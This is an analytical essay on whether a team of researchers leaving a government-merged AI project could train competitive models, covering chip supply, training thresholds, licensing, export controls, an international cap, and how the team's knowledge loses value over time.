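| How many times larger a 10^26 FLOP run is | about 1,700 | about 210 | about 3,900 |

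Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but did slightly worse on several tests of common sense. This is an achievement for a run that used ordinary internet connections and about half as much training text, but Llama 2 was nearly three years old when Covenant-72B came out.

A small team can do much better by starting with a downloaded model, as Prime Intellect did when it built INTELLECT-3 on a model from Z.ai. Prime Intellect used 512 chips for two months. At a quarter of peak speed, that comes to at most 7 × 10^23 FLOP, not much more than Covenant-72B took. INTELLECT-3 scored 81.9% on MMLU-Pro, while the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9%. The testing conditions differed, and INTELLECT-3 reasons at length before it answers, but most of the difference comes from the training Z.ai had already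 done.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because many computers can generate attempts separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-2 with more than 800 computers, but it used a single cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

### How far pooled computing could grow

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the organisers would have to find an enormous number of chips.

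The Covenant-72B network would need more than 40 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, about as many as 10,000 H100s running at a quarter of their maximum speed. A network of that size could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about sixteen months if it lost nothing to slow connections. With the sixfold loss estimated for 10,000 participants, the run would take nearly eight years. A pooled network might grow larger, since Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion worth of equipment, but they did so because mining paid them directly.

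A departing team would also need compute for experiments, and strangers have less reason to donate or rent out their machines for hundreds of failed trials than for one model they can all use. Secrecy is another problem, because every participant in a run like Covenant-72B has a complete copy of the model and the software that trains it, so rivals could join and learn the team's methods. *Agora* avoids sharing the complete model by never giving any one participant all the weights. But Pluralis-8B, the model trained this way, is the smallest of the three, and nobody has yet used the method to train anything close to a frontier model.

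## Whether a departing team could get chips after a forced merger

Volunteers' computers can't replace a data centre, so a departing team would have to rent or buy chips, as every earlier team did. A merger would not necessarily prevent that, because the government could combine the labs' staff, models and leases in one organisation and leave the rest of the chip market alone. But it could also take over data centres, license large training runs, or agree limits with other countries.

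### What a merger would take over

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider the effects of merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of mental task) into a single project. They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but think it could either increase or decrease competition with China and the risk of model weights being stolen. They worry most that it would concentrate power, because the project would have no Western rival to expose its mistakes and little commercial reason to sell its best models. They conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

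Hadshar and Davidson assume that the project would pool Western compute. Pooling would speed up its work, although bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas might slow it down. A project that kept only the chips its labs were already using would leave far more on the market for a departing team than one that took over the cloud companies' data centres.

US law might let the government keep others from training frontier models without formally banning it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and facilities and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If a government project had first claim on enough chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially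 without approval from Congress or the courts.

### How many chips would remain

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that the count is based on peak speed, so a Google chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimates from September 2026 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's xAI add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only 12 million were running, and the five labs used about half.

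Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The table is based on the assumption that they also own 71% of the chips in operation.

| What the merger takes over | Share of running chips, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents left over |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use | 18% | 13 million |
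| Chips that all five labs use | 38% | 10 million |
| Every chip that the five big owners have | 71% | 4.6 million |

At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. That number of chips is about 2% of what would be left even in the last row. Other customers already use most of the remaining chips, but a start-up can find 100,000 today, since Reflection rents roughly this amount from SpaceX. But SpaceX also owns one of the five labs, so a merger could end that lease.

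The labs' share has grown since then. In August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the two companies were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40 to 50% of what is added in 2027. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, they will end the year with about a quarter of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world have about 80% within five years. A merger of the labs in 2030 could therefore take much more compute off the market than the same merger in 2026.

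The merger would also widen the compute gap. The five labs' combined fleet was about five times the size of Anthropic's alone, so a team that wanted a tenth of it would have needed about 610,000 H100s, costing nearly $11 billion a year. A gap five times as wide adds about six months to the team's delay, according to the lag formula used earlier for growing fleets. This assumes that the consolidated entity uses all its chips to advance as fast as it can, though its supervisors might want it to advance slowly.

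### An open chip market

If the government merged the labs and did nothing else, a departing team could lawfully train at any scale it could pay for. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra requirements on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but a developer that meets them can still train models that large.

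Money would limit how much compute the team could get. A run of 10^26 FLOP and the research behind it would cost about $2.3 billion on the assumptions used earlier, which is less than either Reflection or SSI has raised. So a team with famous members could probably afford one serious attempt.

Prices might rise, though. Dylan Patel puts the usual price of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year for each megawatt of data-centre capacity. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt, so it can outbid almost anyone. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, roughly two to four times the current price, to take 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Better chips could offset much of the increase for a training run of fixed size, since he says the newest ones do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.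 But they wouldn't help a team keep up with a rival that buys far more of the same chips.

The consolidated entity might not bid so aggressively for chips. Patel points out that when labs hold back their best models, their revenue per megawatt stalls and they become less able to outbid others. Unless the government paid for its chips, an entity that withheld its models to stop outsiders distilling them would face the same problem. The departing team could then rent more chips, but it would have no frontier model to distill.

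### Licensing at home only

A government could instead require a licence for training runs above some threshold and refuse one to everyone outside the consolidated entity. The team could still lawfully train anything below the threshold, so its level would matter a great deal.

Existing proposals mostly set the threshold at 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP, though they would impose safety duties rather than bans. The US government's AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 to identify the models it controlled. Anthropic also treated 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's AI safety law. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that a 10^26 threshold would miss some capable models. He accepted that 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors,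 because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

A licence that began at 10^26 would hardly restrict a departing team, because most of 2026's Claude models stayed below that threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would still allow a pretraining run as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but Thinking Machines' Inkling would slightly exceed it. A tenfold gap in training compute corresponds to a lag of nine to fifteen months if the team's methods keep pace.

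Either threshold would barely restrict experiments, because a rule that applies to each run separately would let the team run as many small trials as it had the compute for. To restrict the research itself, a government would also have to limit the team's total compute.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and so favour the richest labs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation. A new team of a few dozen people would be one of these smaller developers. A licensing office could also have many applications to judge, since Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306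 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### Leaving the country

A licence that applies only in the United States gives the team a reason to go abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes how the president could stop a whole company from leaving. AI chips fall under export rules that the president can change without Congress, and moving a company's own chips out of the country counts as an export. After declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests. These powers would affect even a company that left its hardware behind, because it would still have to move money and deal with foreign businesses.

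A company that did get out would have trouble replacing what it left behind. Chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could threaten to cut off any that supplied the company. Major international banks would avoid the company for fear of losing their American business. Redwood Research argues that blocking an exit would be much easier than nationalising a lab, because the president can't seize private property without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed such a seizure have expired.

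These powers work against companies because companies have assets to move, such as data centres and model weights, which a departing team does not have. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably still leave with their own money, but thinks that what they remember would probably not be enough for them to compete with the companies that stayed.

Allied countries already host teams of this kind. Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind, and the company has hired from American labs and bought American chips without objection from Washington. The 13,800 processors it financed in March 2026 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four and a half months. European law would impose obligations on a training run of that size but would not forbid it. A licence requirement that applied only in the United States would therefore not stop a determined team from training large models in France.

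But Washington has tolerated this while Mistral was well behind the leading labs. If a few dozen senior researchers resigned from a government project and started a company together in France, they would attract far more attention than people who change jobs one at a time. The president could then restrict chip sales to the company. If the team rented American data centres from abroad instead, the US government could order the cloud companies to stop serving them. The team would also need investors. Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in more than three years, and Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

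### Controls that allies share

If allied governments adopted the same licence, the team would gain nothing by moving between them, because every member country would cap the team's training at the same threshold.

Redwood Research gives several examples of the United States pressuring its allies to follow its policies. It made international banks disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China, and used sanctions to force European compliance with its Iran policy. The chip supply chain also gives the allies a good deal of control over countries that don't join. A data centre in Saudi Arabia, for instance, would depend on imported chips, and the exporting governments could make following the licence rules a condition of sale.

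The US government would have to be willing to let a departing team get chips. The Biden administration required American companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but the government later rescinded that rule and has since been more lenient about chip exports. Redwood Research doesn't think this leniency would extend to a frontier lab that tried to leave, because chip exports earn money for American companies and a lab's departure would not. This argument is weaker for a small group of former employees, who might become customers of those companies.

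China would remain outside the merger. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than half of what OpenAI uses. That is still equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a week if one developer had them all, but many companies share them. A team of American researchers would also need the Chinese government's consent to work there, and their own government would have strong reasons to object.

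### An international cap

A worldwide agreement could close these gaps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI drafted one, for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly for decades. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

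Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The table compares these limits with the other thresholds and with models described earlier. Costs cover only chip rental for the final run, at the prices used throughout.

| Training compute | What applies | Cost of the run | A model near this size |
|---|---|---|---|
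| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins in the MIRI draft | $22,500 | Pluralis-8B, at 2.6 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban begins in the MIRI draft | $2.25 million | Olmo 3, at 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU duties; Anthropic's proposed threshold | $22.5 million | Inkling, at 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework | $225 million | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models |

The ban would limit a departing team to 10^24 FLOP of training. Even DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10^24, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

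They also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, they would take about a month to perform 10^22 FLOP and nearly eight years to perform 10^24. A small group could therefore do modest research unsupervised, but any run close to the banned size would need a monitored facility. Unlike a licence for single runs, the chip limit also restricts experiments.

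A fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years. The cap could become ineffective even sooner, since Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base version with a run of only about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold for the proposed ban.

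For this reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues admit this is controversial and would normally be a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the cap effective. A new design like the Transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, could erase about two years of safety margin at once. Inspectors would check that the permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations.

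This is by far the harshest of the four settings for a departing team. Its members could lawfully train a model on the scale of Olmo 3 at most, and they would probably break the research rules if they used their old lab's unpublished methods to make it stronger. They might have no reason to leave, because the same limits would apply to the consolidated entity. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

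### Whether cheaper frontier training undermines a cap

Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP started an argument about agreements of this kind. backslashN called it really bad news for plans that rely on verifying compute, citing Plan A, a deal between the United States and China proposed by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, companies could keep researching better methods but would have to publish them. Publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of the results. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan allows for, and that a pause could not last as long.

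Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Training the strongest Claude models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov guesses that the large model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 might take 1.5 × 10^27. If serious danger begins with models of that size, the disclosure changes little.

Nesov is right that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is the number that matters, but nobody outside the labs knows it. Sacks spoke of about 10^27 FLOP for leading models. If a worrying model needs only 10^26, improvements in methods would bring it under any given cap about fifteen months earlier than a 10^27 model at the sixfold rate, or about two years earlier at the threefold rate. That loss would be serious for a pause of three or four years but modest for an agreement meant to last decades, where the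 research restrictions matter more.

The disclosure most weakens rules with a threshold of 10^26, as McCandlish himself concluded. He added that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A cap of 10^24 is still one hundredth of the 2026 Claude models' upper limit.

Under Plan A, a departing team's knowledge of new methods would no longer be an advantage, because those methods would be public. Its prospects would depend almost entirely on access to chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this access would spread. The plan allows the world's compute to grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so more and more companies and countries would have the chips and methods to advance dangerously fast if the deal broke down.

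Forethought leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments stop the growth of hardware and let capability rise slowly through better methods. It sees safety as the main drawback, because raising capability through better methods is probably more dangerous than raising it with more compute. Unlike progress in hardware, progress in methods is also likely to leak to secret projects. Forethought suggests limiting the leaks with stronger security, with methods that help only in very large runs, and with software designed so closely around the official projects' hardware that it runs badly on anything else. Computer security would do little about researchers who resign, because they would remember the methods. The other two measures could still work against a departing team, since it might lack the machines that make those methods useful.

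## What a departing team's knowledge is worth, and how long it lasts

If compute determines who can build frontier models, a departing team could leak only ideas. The risk depends on who gets them. A team with few chips can do little with a better way of training very large models, but a company that already has a million chips could use it in its next run.

### What the researchers know

Some of what researchers remember is much easier to use without a large cluster than the rest.

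| Kind of knowledge | Example | Use without much compute | Use to a lab with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Mixtures of experts | Good | Small, since it has read the same papers |
| Unpublished results, including failures | Which ideas stopped working in large runs | Partial | Large, for a while |
| Engineering practice | Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together | Small | Large, if its systems are similar |
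| Judgement about experiments | Knowing when to drop an idea | Good | Very large |

A former employee can fill in settings that a published paper left out, but a lab that already trains large models will have found most of them for itself.

Unpublished results are worth more. Many of them are failures, because most ideas fail at some stage of testing. In the earlier illustration, a lab tries 200 ideas, and its trials cost seven times as much as its final run. A departing team that remembered which ten ideas had survived could test only those. If it still trained two full-size models as rehearsals, its trials would cost about three times as much as the final run, and the whole programme would cost about half as much as before. But the team saves this money only once, because for its next model it needs new ideas that nobody has tested.

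A remembered result can also mislead. If the old lab never understood why a method worked, its former staff can't be sure it will work with different data or a smaller model. An idea that failed may have failed because of a bug.

Using such results may also be illegal. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly extracting confidential information from job candidates. A consolidated entity could sue too, though it would first have to discover that somebody was using its methods.

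Practical engineering knowledge is the hardest kind to use without chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The cause was one obscure debugging setting, which would normally have taken two or three days to find. An engineer who has dealt with such failures is very useful to a company that runs jobs at that scale, but on 500 chips the problem might never occur.

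A lab that has chips still has to do this work. Elon Musk said in November 2026 that a software rewrite was one reason xAI's Grok 4.8 was taking longer to develop, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). xAI had replaced two standard packages with its own systems for reinforcement learning and inference.

Good judgement about experiments helps a small team a great deal because the team can run so few, but it is worth even more money to a large lab. If better choices saved a tenth of the research compute, a programme the size of the one assumed for Thinking Machines' Inkling would save $26 million, and OpenAI would have saved $800 million in 2025. This may partly explain the extreme pay at leading labs, where jhallard thinks a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

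### The same team, alone and at a large lab

An example with invented numbers shows how much the destination matters. Suppose a company outside the merger has half as many chips as the consolidated entity, and its methods are a third as efficient. A departing team has a hundredth of the entity's chips, but its methods are as good as the entity's on the day it leaves. The lags below assume that methods improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and that everyone's compute stays the same.

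| | Compute | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 12 months |
| Team alone | 1/100 | 1 | 1/100 | 31 months |
| Company with the team | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 5 months |

Alone, the team hardly threatens the entity's lead, but it could still do harm if a capability the entity had two and a half years earlier was already dangerous. If the same people join the company instead, they cut its lag from twelve months to five.

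In practice they would cut it by less, and not at once. jhallard points out that a lab knows immediately how to use extra chips but may struggle to use an improvement that depends on another lab's architecture. A lab builds its infrastructure and its staff's expertise around the kind of model it has chosen, which can limit what it can try even a year later. The company might have to rebuild part of its training system before it could make much use of the newcomers' knowledge.

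Possible recipients include Amazon or Microsoft, if the merger left them out, and Chinese developers. Export rules and sanctions can stop a company from moving its data centres abroad much more easily than they can stop one person from taking a job.

### What a few people can take with them

No single researcher knows everything needed to build a frontier model. jhallard lists specialities including architecture, optimisation, the details of reinforcement learning, alignment, and numerical stability (keeping small rounding errors from ruining a run). A departing team may lack experts in some of them.

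Suppose a year's sixfold improvement came equally from five of these fields, so that each contributed a factor of about 1.4. A team with experts in only three would take away an improvement of

$$6^{3/5} \approx 2.9$$

which is about half of the full sixfold. The loss would be smaller if improvements in different fields overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found for many refinements to the Transformer. It would be larger if a method worked only when experts from several fields built it together.

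A few dozen well-chosen people could cover every field. They would also bring trust and long experience of working together, which are among the things Axios says research programmes depend on. But they would have to stay together. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and she reportedly returned to OpenAI.

Departures would also hurt the consolidated entity. In jhallard's scenario, a government pressures a lab, and three or four crucial people leave within a month. Managers have to reorganise the research teams, and new people have to learn fragile systems that only their predecessors understood. Those who stay work fewer late nights and spend more time documenting their decisions to protect themselves. A job the government has ordered takes twice as long as usual.

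Such a slowdown would lower the frontier the departing team has to match. If the entity's methods improved fourfold in the next year instead of sixfold, a team that learned nothing new would end the year with a quarter of the entity's efficiency instead of a sixth.

OpenAI's history suggests the slowdown might be small. It lost at least eleven people to Anthropic and still held first place on Chatbot Arena until March 2024. A merged organisation would be better protected than OpenAI was, because it would have experts in each field from several former companies.

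Google's case is harder to interpret. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Google's position looked shakier after setbacks with Gemini and an exodus of leading researchers, including its chief scientist. Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. That October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the new version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, eight points behind the leader. But the setbacks may have caused some of the resignations, and the model was released too soon after the departures for them to explain much of its weakness.

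### Meta and xAI had the chips

Meta and xAI are examples of the opposite case, since they have plenty of chips and are trying to buy the knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Meta's lab had about five-sixths as many chips as Anthropic, and xAI had more than half as many. If their methods were as good as Anthropic's, Meta would be about five weeks behind Anthropic and xAI less than five months behind, according to the lag formula.

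Both companies also spent heavily on people. According to Axios, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the training-data supplier Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, which agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion.

For a time this seemed to be working. In early June 2026 only two labs had a model above 50 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, but by mid-July six did, including xAI and Meta, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, nine points behind the leader. By that measure xAI reached the frontier in August, when Grok 4.6 scored 61, two points behind Claude Opus 5 and 23 points above Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

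Both companies were behind again on version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in late October. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Gemini came next at 50, so no Grok or Muse model on the list can have scored higher. xAI had launched a newer model, Grok 4.7, only a month earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

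In November, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored slightly higher than Muse Wonder, although Meta's lab uses more chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, than all Chinese companies together own. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which led one of the index's nine tests in October.

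The change of index exaggerates how far xAI fell. Version 5 relies more on private tests, and open-weight models also fell further behind when it was introduced. Meta's model uses much less computing power per answer than Anthropic's, costing $6.95 per task versus $26.54. But that doesn't explain its score, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task.

So a large supply of chips is not enough to stay at the frontier. SpaceX seems to have reached a similar conclusion about some of its chips, since it has agreed to rent them to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.

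It is less clear what Meta and xAI lacked, but it may have been tacit knowledge. Meta recruited from several labs, and some of its most prized hires soon left, so the group may have lacked the years of shared work that a departing team would bring. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind in both model development and model performance.

Another possibility is that they lacked data from users. jhallard describes a cycle in which the best models attract the most users, whose preferences and difficult requests then help the lab train its next model. A departing team would have no users at first, and its members could not have memorized this data.

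Meta and xAI may also have used their chips differently from the leaders, perhaps running fewer experiments. And both had plenty of compute, so their record doesn't show how well a team with excellent knowledge would do without much compute.

The two companies do give an idea of how quickly a recipient can absorb knowledge. Meta made the Scale AI deal in June 2025 and passed 50 on the old index about thirteen months later. If a company took that long after joining forces with a departing team, much of the team's knowledge would be out of date before the company was fully using it.

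### How knowledge ages

Leading labs keep a lot of their work secret, but outsiders still learn from papers, products, and people who change jobs. A consolidated entity could stop publishing and keep its best models internal. Fewer people would move between companies, too, because the main domestic rivals would no longer exist.

Consider again a team with a tenth of the entity's training compute and, on the day its members resign, equally good methods. Over the next year the entity improves its methods sixfold and reveals nothing, while the team learns nothing new. The team's efficiency is now a sixth of the entity's, and its effective compute is

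$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{60}$$

of the entity's. If neither side's training compute has grown, the team's lag has increased from about 15 months to 27. After a second year like this it would have 1/360 of the entity's effective compute and be 39 months behind.

This is a worst case, because the team would do its own research. If it progressed at 35% of the entity's pace, the figure from the model that Tadepalli uses, its methods would improve about 1.9-fold in a year while the entity's improved sixfold. The team would then have about a third of the entity's efficiency and about 1/32 of its effective compute. Papers and open-weight models from companies outside the merger would help the team further.

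Exact settings and training data mixtures probably go out of date quickly, since labs change them with every model. Engineering practice lasts about as long as the hardware it applies to. Broad judgement can last for years. The belief in scale that Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI was still a good guide when they signed contracts for gigawatts of capacity.

The team's value to a large lab fades even if its members forget nothing. In the example with the outside company, the team knows methods three times as efficient as the company's. If the company improves its own methods sixfold a year, it catches up in about seven months. A rule that made leavers wait a year before joining a competitor could remove most of the benefit of hiring them, apart from their judgement. As jhallard notes, California doesn't allow non-compete agreements, so researchers there can now move freely between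 labs, and the government would probably need a new law to impose the wait.

Later resignations would matter as much as the first ones, because the first group's knowledge would go out of date. Each new recruit from the entity would bring the departing team up to date in one field. If two or three people followed every few months, the team could keep learning what the entity had discovered, including work it never published.

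### Losing the AI research assistants

Departing researchers would also lose their employer's internal AI models, which now do much of the research work. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

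Claude is especially good at carrying out experiments toward a goal that someone else has set. In one test, Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

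Anthropic also had Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But at about $22 an hour, a small team with access to the model could afford this kind of help.

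Choosing the experiments is still mainly a human job, and for now the entity's models can't easily replace a departing researcher's judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and had its models suggest an alternative. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time.

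Estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an outside assessment from early April, estimates that AI speeds up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6-fold, and AI progress as a whole only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. Engineering is only part of a researcher's work, and experiments still have to wait for chips. The assessment also warns that people tend to overestimate the benefit, because they shift towards tasks that AI does well.

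The smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth for early 2026, because it allows for the other things that limit progress. On that estimate, losing all AI help would slow research by about 15%, so a team with a tenth of the compute would improve its methods at about 30% of the entity's pace instead of 35%. If the assistants multiplied research labour by four, the same calculation gives a pace of about 17% of the entity's. The loss has probably grown since the spring, because AI models were improving quickly. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points, to 76%, in the six months to May 2026.

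The team wouldn't have to work without AI, though. If the entity still sold its models, the team might be able to buy access, but the entity could refuse. jhallard mentions reports that xAI's staff used Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. If refused, the team could run an open-weight model on its own chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be an excellent substitute for general command-line work but a poorer one for scientific research and for changing real software. In Artificial Analysis' tests in October 2026, open-weight models wrote changes that a maintainer would accept at most 28% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5.5.
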